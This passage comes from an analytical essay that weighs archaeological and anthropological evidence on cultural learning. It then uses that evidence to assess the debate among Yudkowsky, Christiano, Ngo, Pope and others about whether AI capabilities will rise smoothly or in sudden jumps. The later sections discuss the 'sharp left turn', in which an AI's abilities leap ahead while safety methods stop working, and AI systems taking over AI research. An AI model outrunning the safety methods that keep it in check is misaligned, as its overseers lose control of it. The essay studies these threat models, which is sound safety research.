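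However, better preservation of recent sites probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Colagè and d'Errico cite a study that tested this explanation for the sharp rise in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago. It concluded that the rise was real.

### Explorers without local knowledge

Stranded explorers come close to a natural experiment, because they had the same kind of brain as the local people but lacked their knowledge. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills starved at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where Aboriginal people had long lived. The local Yandruwandha gave the explorers food, and their companion John King survived by staying with the Yandruwandha. The explorers had copied the local practice of eating a fern called nardoo, but they may have left out the part of the preparation that gets rid of an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1.

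All 129 men on Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition of the 1840s died, most of them on or near King William Island, in a region where Inuit had lived for centuries. The expedition had been icebound nearby for more than a year and a half, but the men apparently did not work out how to live there in that time.

These cases count most strongly against the idea that people survive mainly by improvising. But illness had also weakened Franklin's men, and more than a hundred of them were trying to survive in country that supported only small, scattered Inuit camps. Even skilled hunters might have starved in a group that size. Disasters also attract more attention than journeys people survived, so the famous failures are a biased sample.

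Sterelny (2023) objects in *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise* that an observant person could discover almost any single fact that local foragers know about their surroundings. But one person could not discover all of it in time, since foragers may recognise hundreds or even thousands of plants. On this view, culture mainly lets people learn far more than they could alone.

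A community can know more than any one member could learn, even with help. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes BaYaka foragers in central Africa who use 32 medicinal plants, though no individual in the study knew them all. Researchers have recorded gorillas using nine of these plants and chimpanzees using six.

Sterelny also argues that much of this knowledge is skill rather than a set of fixed steps. An expert tracker can interpret a combination of footprints that no teacher ever pointed out, which takes practice and judgement as well as instruction. Individual intelligence therefore matters even when someone is learning an inherited craft.

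The first people to reach Australia had no locals to teach them, yet their descendants occupied most of the continent within a few thousand years. Human groups can therefore build up local knowledge from scratch, but Burke and Wills had only months to learn what takes whole communities many generations.

The explorers' failure shows that a human brain was not enough without the right knowledge. The brain also matters, since a chimpanzee adopted by the Inuit would not have learned to build a kayak. But none of this evidence compares human brains with chimpanzee brains, so it leaves open how good a brain has to be to acquire that knowledge.

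### Tasmania's toolkit

If a population loses technology while its members' brains stay the same, individual ability can't explain the change. Tasmania is the best-known proposed case. Rising seas separated it from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago and left a few thousand people without outside contact. Henrich's 2004 paper lists skills that Tasmanians probably lost before Europeans arrived, including how to make bone tools, nets, fishing spears and fitted clothing for cold weather. He attributes the losses to the small number of learners.

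The evidence for an overall decline in the Tasmanian toolkit is disputed. According to *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, a later review of the archaeology found that Tasmanians gave up simple bone tools but went on to make more complex things, including stone tools, clothes and canoes.

People can also abandon a tool because they need it less. If Tasmanians used bone points mainly to make warm clothing, for example, a milder climate could have made the points less useful. To show that a population was too small to keep a skill, researchers would have to rule out that people no longer found the skill worth the effort, which is difficult thousands of years later.

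Henrich and colleagues say their theory depends little on the Tasmanian case because other observations and experiments support it. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it means the case illustrates how knowledge might be lost more than it proves that knowledge was lost.

### Do larger populations have richer toolkits?

In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten island societies in Oceania at around the time of early European contact, and found that larger populations generally had more kinds of tool. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71 kinds, while Malekula, with about 1,100, had 13. Hawaii therefore had about 250 times as many people as Malekula and between five and six times as many kinds of tool.

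Islands suit this question because the sea limits how many outsiders people can learn from. But ten societies is a small sample, and not all of them fit the pattern. The Trobriand Islands, for example, had about 8,000 people and frequent contact with their neighbours, but only 19 kinds of tool.

Results from elsewhere depend on how people get their food. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, studied 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. *Tool use as adaptation*, by contrast, reports that North American hunter-gatherers had richer toolkits where the environment was riskier. Specialised tools are most valuable where a failed hunt could mean starvation. Foragers who frequently move also have to carry what they own, so they may know how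 to make many things they don't keep.

In 2016 Vaesen, Collard and two co-authors argued that population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity. They repeated Vaesen's doubts about whether learners seek out the best performer, and pointed to several studies by Collard's group that found no link between population and toolkits. *Expanding the causal menu* cites a tally by Collard and others in which more than two-thirds of tests did not support the link.

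Henrich and colleagues replied that foragers do learn from successful people outside the family. Children learn first from their parents and later from others who are clearly better, especially at skills that vary a lot. The Aka of central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters and respected shamans. Henrich and colleagues also applied their point about census counts to the negative studies, many of which covered groups in close contact with their neighbours.

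This second reply is reasonable, but it makes positive results based on a census hard to interpret too. The problem affects the island comparison less than most. Henrich and colleagues similarly argue that if counting tool parts is a bad way to measure complexity, as Vaesen's group complained, then the negative studies that used the same counts are also uninformative.

Having more people to learn from may not always help. In one laboratory chain experiment, paper planes improved when each person saw one earlier maker's work, but not when they saw the work of two or four, perhaps because there was too much to remember. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* discusses models in which groups do best if they are only partly connected, because they can then develop different solutions before combining them. The evidence therefore supports some effect of population and contact,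 but not a simple rule that more is better.

*Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (2024), by Gunasekaram and colleagues, looks for a similar effect in chimpanzees. The researchers used genetic similarity to estimate which populations had exchanged migrants, then compared this with foraging behaviour at 35 study sites. Populations with closer genetic ties were more likely to share the most complex techniques, which use several tools together. The link was weaker for simpler behaviour.

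Female chimpanzees usually move to a new group when they mature, so they could carry techniques with them. If every group could easily reinvent a technique, migration would matter less, so a link between migration and technique is awkward for the view that ape cultures lie wholly inside the zone of latent solutions. But nobody observed the techniques spreading, and genes and customs can also share a geographic pattern because related populations live in similar forests or have similar inherited tendencies.

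Population size may also affect how well other animals retain what they learn. *The effect of habitat health and environmental change on cultural diversity* reports that small populations of Dupont's lark, a songbird, have less varied songs than large ones. The loss of learned behaviour in shrinking populations is therefore probably not limited to humans or to tools.

### How sudden the human rise was

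This table puts the human rise on different timescales, assuming a split six million years ago and generations of 25 years.

| Time since | Years | Generations | Share of time since the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split from chimpanzees | 6,000,000 | 240,000 | 100% |
| Many-step stone tools | 600,000 | 24,000 | 10% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 12,000 | 5% |
| Farming | 12,000 | 480 | 0.2% |
| Writing | 5,000 | 200 | 0.08% |
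| Industry | 250 | 10 | 0.004% |

Almost everything people cite as proof of human superiority happened very quickly by the standards of genetic evolution. Natural selection can spread a useful gene, such as the one for digesting milk, within a few hundred generations. Industrialisation began only about ten generations ago, which is far too recent for a better brain to have evolved, so the growth since then must have had other causes.

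The same period is much longer on a cultural timescale. Farmers have had about 480 generations to pass on and improve their methods, and people can also learn from one another many times within a generation. Change in the Stone Age was slow even by this measure. After allowing for errors in dating and counting, Paige put the highest plausible rate after the speed-up at about eight extra steps in the most complex tools per 100,000 years. That is about one step every 13,000 years, or 500 generations, so no toolmaker could have noticed the trend.

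Even industrial-era growth looks gradual when measured in years. Britain's economy grew by about 1–2% a year during the Industrial Revolution, and at 2% an economy takes 35 years to double. World output grew fastest in the decades after the Second World War, when it doubled in about 15 years, and it has never doubled in as little as four years.

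## Whether the human case is evidence about AI at all

Even if the human rise looks gradual when measured in years, a modest change to the ape brain still preceded an enormous change in what a species could do. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this is evidence about minds in general, because it suggests that a small improvement in design can bring a huge gain in ability. Paul Christiano thinks it is mostly evidence about natural selection, which had never favoured apes for being good at engineering. If Christiano is right, comparing humans with chimpanzees is little help in predicting how abruptly AI will improve, whichever account of human success is correct.

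### Yudkowsky's argument from apes

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky points out that humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and have brains with similar overall anatomy, yet humans can do vastly more. He suggests that general intelligence may have a critical threshold, just as a machine may become far more powerful when someone fits the last gear. If so, a few final changes could make an AI system suddenly far more capable.

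He said that the comparison only "lightly suggests" a threshold. Several million years is long enough for many improvements to the brain, and the gap could be their sum. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, written shortly before, he had guessed at such a series, in which apes that were good at modelling others became better at modelling themselves, which helped language to develop. He guessed that language then led to politics, where anyone who could outwit a rival had an advantage.

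He also pointed to a burst of sophisticated artefacts a few tens of thousands of years ago. That point now looks weak, because signs of modern behaviour appeared earlier in Africa, then disappeared and reappeared.

Yudkowsky also argues from brain size. Large brains need a lot of energy, so natural selection enlarges them only while the benefits of extra tissue outweigh that burden. In *New report*, a 2013 summary of his longer paper, he reads the growth of hominid brains as evidence that the returns on brain size were rising, presumably because better wiring made each addition more useful. In *Hard Takeoff*, he contrasts the roughly five million years hominid brains took to grow fivefold with the five minutes in which an AI might spread to 5,000 times as much hardware.

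But these returns are measured in surviving offspring. In Muthukrishna's simulations, a growing stock of knowledge also made larger brains worth having, so rising returns don't show that brainpower alone was responsible.

Yudkowsky thinks the quality of individual minds matters more than their number. He writes that four chimpanzees can't replace one human, and that a thousand scientists who talk to one another can't match a single mind that has read and connected all their papers. But the chimpanzee example doesn't distinguish between the two accounts, because the human in it has a culture to draw on. It would need to compare the chimpanzees with a human who grew up outside any culture.

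Yudkowsky's dialogue *Surprised by Brains* includes a sceptic who says that if early humans are good at exchanging ideas, chimpanzees should be 95% as good. The reply is that returns on brain complexity may be discontinuous. Learning might compound during childhood, for example, or slightly better abstraction might let a mind find good ideas much faster. Yudkowsky doesn't choose between these possibilities.

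### Hanson's view

Apart from the 2013 summary, Yudkowsky wrote all these pieces while debating the economist Robin Hanson on a blog in late 2008. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the two debated again live in June 2011. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as expecting some AI to race ahead of everyone else within "weeks or hours". Hanson expected many small innovations spread across many developers.

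*Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson's summary after the live debate, credits human dominance to culture. Language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, while free hands and wider travels gave people more use for it. Culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, so humans could pull far ahead without any major change in brain design. Chimpanzees also couldn't copy humans or work with them well enough to share in the gains, the way societies that came late to farming or industry could.

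Hanson adds that whatever first set humans apart made the population they could support grow faster, but didn't immediately make it larger. Similarly, crossing the threshold in Henrich's model changes whether skill rises or falls long before it changes the level of skill. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he attributes language and cultural evolution to several modest improvements in the brain. He says evidence of important differences in brain architecture between humans and other primates would influence him.

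Hanson's expectations about AI have held up less well. He cited Cyc, a project that gave a computer a large store of knowledge, as a promising direction. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that his view required custom engineering for each skill, which implied that deep learning couldn't work. But Hanson also predicted that advanced AI would depend mainly on "vast mental content and computational resources", which describes today's language models rather well.

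### Christiano's reply

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay but still gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance. He accepts that humans leapt ahead of chimpanzees, and his reply concerns why they did.

A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on inventing technology, doing science or passing on knowledge. Those abilities must overlap somewhat with skills it does need, since otherwise humans would never have evolved, but natural selection hasn't favoured them directly. Simple changes might therefore make a chimpanzee much better at them, just as a few lessons can greatly improve a beginner's skill.

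The traits that natural selection favours can also change quickly. Once a species' circumstances make cultural learning valuable, selection can begin to favour it, and many easy improvements may be available. An ability that had barely changed for millions of years could then improve very fast.

Natural selection doesn't prepare for such a change, because it can't favour a skill that will only help descendants many generations later. It also acts on individuals, while much of the benefit of culture goes to the group. Christiano thinks people barely benefit as individuals from passing on what they know.

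Reproductive success can improve gradually while an ability that selection had not favored improves abruptly. Christiano sees the same pattern in technology, where features that nobody is trying to improve change rapidly all the time. But AI developers want useful systems from the start and will take easy gains in usefulness when they find them, so usefulness should rise more smoothly than it did between apes and humans. He allows that a single training run can suddenly begin to reward a previously neglected skill, but doubts that this happens to the field as a whole.

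This argument is compatible with jumps on particular measures. If developers ignored a skill for years and then began to train for it, scores on that skill could jump without much change in how useful the systems were overall.

Christiano also puts a limit on how much the human case should change anyone's view. Someone might think, before considering human evolution, that natural selection had a 40% chance of producing such a leap for the reasons he gives, even if intelligence has no steep steps. Seeing the leap can then multiply their odds in favour of steep steps by at most 1/0.4, or 2.5. If they began with a 25% belief in steep steps, they should end at no more than about 45%.

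When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky objected that theories that explain away an awkward case often have a low prior probability. If that probability is 5% instead of 40%, the odds can rise twentyfold, and the same person could go from 25% to 87%. But 5% seems too low, because it is ordinary biology that natural selection can't plan ahead and acts mainly on individuals. The only speculative part is whether this was enough to cause the leap.

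### Why other animals lack advanced culture

The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined the reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He focused on culture because so much intellectual work consists of absorbing and building on what others know. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes could make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. By "simple" he meant changes that could evolve in, say, 100,000 years under moderately strong selection for early forms of culture. That is about a sixtieth of the time since the human and chimpanzee lines split.

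Ngo thinks chimpanzees have fairly good general cognitive skills, such as memory, and fairly good social skills, such as reading emotions. He thinks they seriously lack cultural skills, by which he means language, imitation and teaching. (In Herrmann's battery, copying a solution counted as a social skill, so the two classifications differ.) Ngo considered three explanations and estimated how likely each was to be the most important.

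| Why other animals lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's credence | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Such skills are not very useful without near-human general and social skills | 40% | Usefulness could rise abruptly once a system has the other skills |
| Natural selection did not directly favour them | 45% | Developers who do select for them could see smoother progress |
| They are too complex to acquire without near-human general and social skills | 15% | Important abilities could appear quickly once their prerequisites exist |

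Ngo supports the idea that culture isn't useful at first with Lewis and Laland's work on copying, in which a small gain in accuracy makes a skill last much longer. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar linked brain growth to larger social groups, which suggests another possibility, that culture may be more useful to an animal with more companions to learn from.

One commenter objected that skills differ in how hard they are to teach. Better copying might make fishing teachable long before house-building, so the number of skills a group can keep might rise steadily even if each skill has a sharp threshold. Ngo agreed this was a good point, though he thought accurate copying matters more when some skills depend on others.

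Christiano's reply fits best with the idea that selection neglected culture. Language is no use to a speaker without a listener, listeners need some protection from lies, and teachers may get nothing in return. Ngo isn't sure these obstacles are enough to explain the neglect, because animals have evolved other kinds of altruism, often starting with help for relatives, and language could have started the same way. He still gives this explanation the highest credence because he can imagine people breeding useful cultural skills into chimpanzees over a few thousand years.

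The third explanation is harder to judge. Human infants learn language remarkably well, and if general cognition had to improve over a long period before that ability could evolve, selecting chimpanzees for language might have achieved little.

The ape experiments give some support to the neglect explanation. Captive apes can learn to imitate on command, and some chimpanzees in Zambia learned from others a skill that none had invented, so apes seem to have the basic capacity. Muthukrishna's simulations fit the other explanation, that culture isn't useful at first, because copying was worthless until animals had discovered something worth copying. Both explanations could easily be right, because natural selection won't favour a skill that doesn't yet help the individual who has it.

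### What developers might miss

Ngo then asked whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems, and gave this only a 30% chance. He argued that researchers can overlook or dismiss a good idea, as when the field largely wrote off neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. He also doubted that an observer who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees.

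Christiano could answer that sharp jumps are rare in other technologies, where people have presumably overlooked ideas too. Ngo thinks AI may be different because an automatic training process does most of the detailed design, while people contribute mainly at a high level.

An idea found late may therefore have a lot of computing power already available to it. Suppose computing power grows tenfold every two years, and each tenfold increase adds one point to a test score with the current method but would add two with a better one. If someone finds the better method when computers are 1,000 times as powerful as at the start, the score jumps from 3 to 6, which is six years of progress at the old rate. If nobody finds it until they are a million times as powerful, the score jumps from 6 to 12, or twelve years of progress. This is an overhang, and it depends on ideas and computing power multiplying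 each other's effects. If more computing power can instead substitute for a missing idea, its steady growth smooths progress out. Ngo was very uncertain which is true, but thought AI was probably moving towards the case where the effects multiply.

Developers also don't understand in detail how a trained network works, which makes a missing principle harder to notice. Even when they know what they want, they may be unable to train for it. Good feedback can be expensive, and it can be hard to build a realistic training environment or get several AIs to interact in the right way. So developers may train on whatever tasks are easy to measure and hope the skills carry over. Training then resembles natural selection more than Christiano's argument implies, because it selects for something other than usefulness.

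Ngo calls this capabilities misspecification. It seems the most serious of his objections, since even a sensible lab could make this mistake. A lab could want agents that learn well from one another and still train them almost entirely on problems they solve alone.

Ngo himself gives a good argument on the other side. An animal has to manage every part of its life, so one missing ability can make its other abilities worthless. With an AI system, people can fill in for whatever it can't do. A model that writes good code but can't test it is still useful to a programmer, and its usefulness can rise steadily even if it later gains the ability to test code all at once.

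### How much the objections should move anyone

A commenter on Ngo's essay asked why he had moved only slightly towards fast takeoff. On the commenter's reading, Christiano's reply works only if natural selection left simple improvements unused and AI developers do not leave similar ones unused. Multiplying the probabilities of these two conditions, 0.5 and 0.3, gives a 15% chance that both hold, so there is an 85% chance that the reply fails.

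The multiplication assumes that the two answers are independent, but Ngo says they are closely tied. Without that assumption, the chance that both are yes could be anywhere from zero to 30%, so the reply would still fail with a probability of at least 70%.

It is less clear that the two questions capture the reply. Other commenters took a yes to the first question as support for fast takeoff, because if a simple change could transform a chimpanzee, one might transform an AI system too. Ngo explained that he wanted to know whether evolution took an odd route to human abilities or whether any route would have included a steep rise. That is a better question, but people answering the original one might not give this one the same 50%.

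Ngo's own reason for a small update is that the discussion had moved several steps from its starting point, the claim that AIs will improve themselves very fast. The human case is one piece of support for that claim. Christiano argues against that support, and Ngo's essay argues against Christiano's reply. With each step, Ngo is less confident that the argument is still about the right thing, and by the end it leaves out most of the other considerations. Even if Christiano's reply failed completely, that would only restore the human case as one piece of evidence. Ngo also points out that both men expect much faster change than people with mainstream views do.

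### What selection favours and how well it works

Another commenter, Rohin, thinks Ngo misses the point by asking how clever developers are. In his view, Christiano's argument depends on what developers select for. He would expect continuous progress even from developers as clumsy as natural selection, as long as they kept judging AI systems by their usefulness.

He compares this to a physicist who needs abstract algebra for a new problem and learns it quickly thanks to years of related work. A graph would show a sudden jump in the physicist's algebra but not in their physics ability. Calling the late start in algebra an oversight would be odd, because the physicist had been trying to learn physics.

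Rohin also asks whether a monkey with slightly better cultural skills would have more offspring. If it wouldn't, natural selection didn't miss an advantage, because there was none. He also finds it strange to expect more jumps from less capable developers, since finding a breakthrough such as nuclear weapons takes real understanding.

Ngo replied that culture is eventually very useful for reproduction, so one can equally say that evolution was selecting for fitness and doing it badly. He worries that developers are clever enough to find big improvements but may spend a long time looking in the wrong place while an overhang builds up.

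Rohin's objection seems right about the main difference between the two cases. Customers and developers notice within months how useful an AI system is, whereas nothing in a chimpanzee's life rewarded progress towards science. But they select for usefulness only after training. A lab can reject a model that isn't useful and still not know how to train a better one, so misspecification remains a possible source of jumps. Those jumps should be smaller than the human one, because developers would neglect a useful skill for much less time.

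### The 2021 exchange

In his 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted the part of the reply that said natural selection wasn't optimizing for general intelligence, so progress should look at least somewhat different when developers try to build it. But he thought humans still show what is possible, because brains that evolved for making handaxes and outwitting other people can also design nuclear power plants. He reasoned that this can't have taken very many new genes, so some small set of changes must open up many new abilities at once.

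He granted that getting from handaxes to power plants also took new ways of thinking, such as writing and science, that required no change in the brain. That concedes a good deal to the cultural account, because it treats the brain as a necessary first step and attributes much of the later gain to what people learned from one another.

Yudkowsky also complained that the reply shows only that AI may develop differently from apes, which doesn't guarantee smooth development. This is fair, because Christiano's argument only weakens one reason to expect a jump. The case for smooth progress has to come from other evidence, such as the history of other technologies.

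Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI with a nuclear chain reaction to show how small differences can matter. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out. At 1.001 it grows, doubling in almost 700 rounds. Each round of a nuclear reaction lasts a tiny fraction of a second, so the doubling happens very quickly. If each round were a week of AI research, one doubling would take about 13 years. So crossing the threshold of 1 would not by itself make growth abrupt.

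Christiano expects AI to overtake human researchers at about the time it becomes as productive as they are, while it is still improving on a timescale of a year or so. He compares this with culture, which overtook genetic evolution when the two were about equally fast. Yudkowsky asked when in human prehistory that was. Stone tools provide a rough answer. Paige estimates that even the most complex ones changed no faster than natural selection can spread a useful gene. Culture may have changed faster in ways that left no trace, but this evidence suggests that it changed at about the pace of genetic evolution for a very long time before overtaking it.

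Christiano's version could still end in very rapid change. He said that once AI has doubled the speed of all AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three months. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to a year.

### What later AI progress can test

Several of these expectations can be checked. Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed Codex, an early OpenAI system for writing code. Christiano expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, with yearly income starting below $10 million and doubling every year, which would keep it below $320 million after five doublings. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or made a massive leap within two. Faster growth than Christiano predicted would mean he had the rate wrong, but it would support Yudkowsky only if it came in jumps.

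Income is an imperfect measure of this. Christiano noted that arbitrary decisions about when to release a product affect the size of each step, and Yudkowsky noted that competition can keep earnings well below the value a product creates. Repeated tests on the same tasks would be a better measure. Christiano expects systems to move slowly through the range of human performance on many tasks, so it would count against his view if they often went from useless to superhuman in one step without a surge in spending. He thinks such a surge explains much of the progress in Go, where a large team at DeepMind replaced individual programmers.

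Christiano also expects AI to take over AI research gradually. If AI contributed almost nothing until it could suddenly do nearly all of the work, that would be strong evidence against his view. A gradual takeover would be much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's view, which allows for useful early systems followed by a jump. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view predicts strange events at the end and rules out very little before then.

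AI progress won't reveal why chimpanzees lack advanced culture, but Ngo's question of whether developers leave powerful improvements unused is easier to investigate. Researchers can take a model that has been available for some time and measure how much it gains from a simple change that nobody had tried. If such changes often produce large gains, developers do leave powerful improvements unused, and any improvement that works without retraining can reach every copy of the model at once.

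## What each account predicts about sudden AI gains

The cultural-intelligence hypothesis does not settle whether AI will improve smoothly or in jumps. People can agree on how it explains the differences between humans and chimpanzees and still use it to argue for either view. Some say language models absorbed human culture during training, so AI has already had its equivalent of the jump that culture gave humans. Others say AI agents have hardly begun to build on one another's discoveries, so the equivalent jump may still be ahead.

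### Language models had culture from the start

A forum post on takeoff speeds argues for smooth progress. Our ancestors had little culture to learn from and were poor at learning it, and each problem kept the other in place. Once early humans overcame this, their knowledge and their ability to learn it grew together.

Language models avoided that trap because people had put a huge amount of writing on the internet before anyone trained a large model, and training rewarded models for using it from the outset. That writing also changes fairly little from one model to the next. The post therefore predicts that models will improve steadily as they get better at using it. This is a more specific version of Christiano's argument that natural selection only recently began to favour the relevant abilities.

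The post relies heavily on the 2007 comparison of apes and toddlers. The two groups tied on physical problems, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The post also cites feral children, who grew up without human company and are not known for high intelligence. But some suffered extreme neglect, and a fair comparison would be with chimpanzees that grew up apart from other chimpanzees.

The conclusion about AI depends more on two other assumptions. One is that the stock of knowledge stays roughly constant, though the post accepts that this will stop being true once AIs add a lot to it. The other is that models gradually get better at using this knowledge, which the post expects mainly because language models had been improving steadily by the time it was written.

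A forum commenter who largely agrees with Henrich reaches a similar conclusion. The commenter calls cultural accumulation a "zero-to-one discontinuity", because a species can go for ages without any and then take off soon after it manages a little. Speeding up existing accumulation slightly has no such effect. By this reasoning, an AI that was slightly better than people at accumulating culture would join the human economy, like a brilliant professor or a worker who is easy to copy, rather than found its own civilisation.

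An AI worker that is easy to copy is very different from a human one. In a related exchange, someone pointed out that most limits on how people accumulate knowledge are biological. People sleep, age, die and cannot duplicate themselves, so an AI without these limits might accumulate knowledge much faster.

Human history also contains more than one acceleration. A commenter on an essay by Quintin Pope counts at least two, the appearance of modern behaviour and the spread of farming. People had been accumulating culture for a very long time before they began to farm, so being past "one" doesn't rule out another great acceleration. Farming societies took thousands of years to develop industry, though.

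### Pope's estimate of how fast culture is

A "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly grow in many fields at once and the methods for keeping it safe stop working. People who expect one often cite human evolution. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) replies that evolution had a peculiar flaw, because what animals learned during their lives was lost when they died. Pope argues that culture made such a difference because it let humans pass some of that learning on.

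Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. One brain then makes about 1.26 billion updates for each update evolution makes to the species' genes. If one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters lasting culture, culture gains the equivalent of about 126,000 updates per generation. He concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

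These updates differ in kind. A brain update may slightly adjust a few connections in one brain, while a generation of natural selection can shift many genes across a whole population. If we counted that shift as 1,000 updates, culture would be only about 126 times as fast. Much of what a brain learns, such as how to balance its own body, is also useless to anyone else.

The share that people keep is also a guess, and the answer depends entirely on it. If they kept one part in a million, culture would be about 1,260 times as fast as genes, and at one part in a billion the two would be about equally fast.

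It also matters whether a culture gains new knowledge or only replaces what is lost as each generation dies. If an apprentice learns everything a master knew, the total amount of knowledge is the same after the master dies as it was before the apprentice started. Nearly all cultural learning must have been like this for most of prehistory, since stone tools changed so slowly.

Pope's estimate reasonably supports the claim that lifetime learning is far faster than genetic change, though it doesn't measure how fast culture improved. If lifetime learning is that much faster, a species can progress much more quickly once it begins to retain more of what each generation learns.

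### What AI developers already keep

Pope thinks AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They spend most of their computing power on training one large model, whereas evolution spread its resources over countless short-lived learners. Developers start each new model from scratch, but they use much more computing power each time. If every model takes ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together took about 11% as much as the newest, so even perfect reuse of that work would add little. If computing power only doubled each time, reuse could almost double the total, which is still far less than a factor of 100,000.

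This calculation covers training but leaves out what models work out while people use them. One of Pope's critics suggests explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat to see whether it still knows it. An agent without shared memory is in much the same position as Pope's animals, except that it starts with a great deal of human culture.

How much effort this wastes depends on how often agents rediscover the same things. If rediscovery takes up a quarter of each run's effort, perfect notes would let the same agents do a third more work. If it takes up nine-tenths, they would do ten times as much. The benefit could be larger if notes let agents finish tasks that no single run could.

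A related argument starts from the fact that people have much the same brains as their ancestors 100,000 years ago, yet have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons. They did this without anyone from outside giving them bigger brains or better teaching materials, whereas language models have improved mainly because people gave them more data, more layers and better training. On this view, a comparable leap in AI capability would come when systems can keep learning by themselves, regardless of model scale.

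Others have asked whether long chains of reasoning recreate the imbalance that Pope describes, since a model may work through many steps before training changes it once. One reply is that developers can train a model directly on its reasoning. Evolution, by contrast, cannot write what an animal learned into its offspring's genes.

### How Pope thinks AI could still speed up

Pope still considers a fast takeoff possible. AIs could contribute to AI research, and progress might speed up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar case and estimates that AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. AIs could also seek out new training data. For example, an AI trying to get better at bioengineering might collect and analyse biological data much faster than human scientists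 can.

He expects either process to cause a smaller jump than culture did, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than any before it. He also doubts that an AI can get far in a new field without gathering data from that field, so he expects the gains to be less general.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). He argues that both processes closely resemble what humans did with culture. AIs that improve AI research are like people working out how to teach others, and AIs that seek out training data are like people preparing lessons for their children. He sees no reason why research wouldn't accelerate by orders of magnitude if an AI could do a human researcher's job at machine speed and in many copies.

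Mowshowitz accepts that AI may take over research one task at a time, but he thinks the whole change would still take only a few years, which he counts as a sharp turn. That could be a fast takeoff without any discontinuity, so he and Pope partly disagree about how abrupt a change must be to count as "sharp".

Mowshowitz and Pope also disagree about whether human evolution is evidence about sudden AI gains. Mowshowitz argues that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, people would rightly have become less worried about such gains, so its rapid development should make them more worried. Pope replies that the human jump was almost certain even if minds in general have no tendency to jump, so it provides almost no evidence about such a tendency.

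Christiano's version of this reasoning put the chance of seeing a sudden human gain without steep steps at 40%, and Pope in effect raises it to nearly 100%. At 90%, someone who began with a 25% belief in steep steps should end at no more than about 27%, instead of the 45% that follows from Christiano's figure. Mowshowitz is right that the human case is some evidence for steep steps, but it is very weak evidence if Pope is right about the cause.

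The same reply describes culture as releasing about nine orders of magnitude (a billion times) more optimisation power, while the essay's estimate was a factor of 100,000. The larger number seems to count everything people learn, including what they don't pass on. Pope can be right about the cause with either number, but the difference shows that these estimates only loosely constrain the size of the jump.

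### Whether culture was a new kind of search

The critic who brought up GPT-4 also thinks Pope is wrong about what changed in human evolution. Animals already pass on a good deal without genes. Many young animals imitate their parents or receive useful microbes from them, and young beavers can inherit a dam. Passing on some of what is learned in a lifetime is so useful that many ways of doing it have evolved, so it would be surprising if a vast amount of learning that was easy to pass on had still been lost each generation.

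The critic also cites mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another animal perform it. About a tenth of the neurons in two parts of a monkey's brain behave this way, which the critic takes as a sign of ample capacity for imitation. This is weak evidence, because monkeys still seem to be poor at copying new skills. But they could lack something other than capacity, as the critic believes.

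In the critic's alternative account, culture started a second evolutionary search alongside the genetic one. Ideas spread from brain to brain, and the ones that spread best survive. This search uses many brains at once, continues when individuals die and runs faster than genetic evolution. It took off when each person who held an idea passed it on, on average, to more than one other person. It found things such as fire, language and trade.

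Jumps are more likely on this account because one small missing piece could delay the whole search. The critic's example is a world in which anyone who repeats a particular string of 128 bits can cast a powerful spell. An animal might well be able to copy it but would gain nothing until it found the string.

Pope answered that the channels animals use are saturated, so they give each generation a fixed advantage. Suppose young animals learn 100 useful facts from their parents, and each generation loses as many facts as it discovers. After 1,000 generations, the young still learn 100 facts, whereas they would learn 1,100 if each generation had discovered one more fact than it lost.

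The critic doubted that these channels were full and compared language to a modem, which lets an ordinary telephone wire carry far more data without changing the wire. Brains could already learn from others, and language might similarly have let them learn much more.

The models of cumulative culture support part of each position. In them, knowledge can stop growing because losses match gains, even if learners could hold much more. The plateau Pope describes could therefore have this cause, and a small improvement in copying could end it, as the critic suggests. But a new search process can start suddenly and still take a long time to find anything important.

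If the critic is right, AI might be missing something as small as a good format for agents' notes or a reliable way to check them. Neither would require a larger model, and it would be hard to predict when someone would find either one.

### Models as cultural technologies

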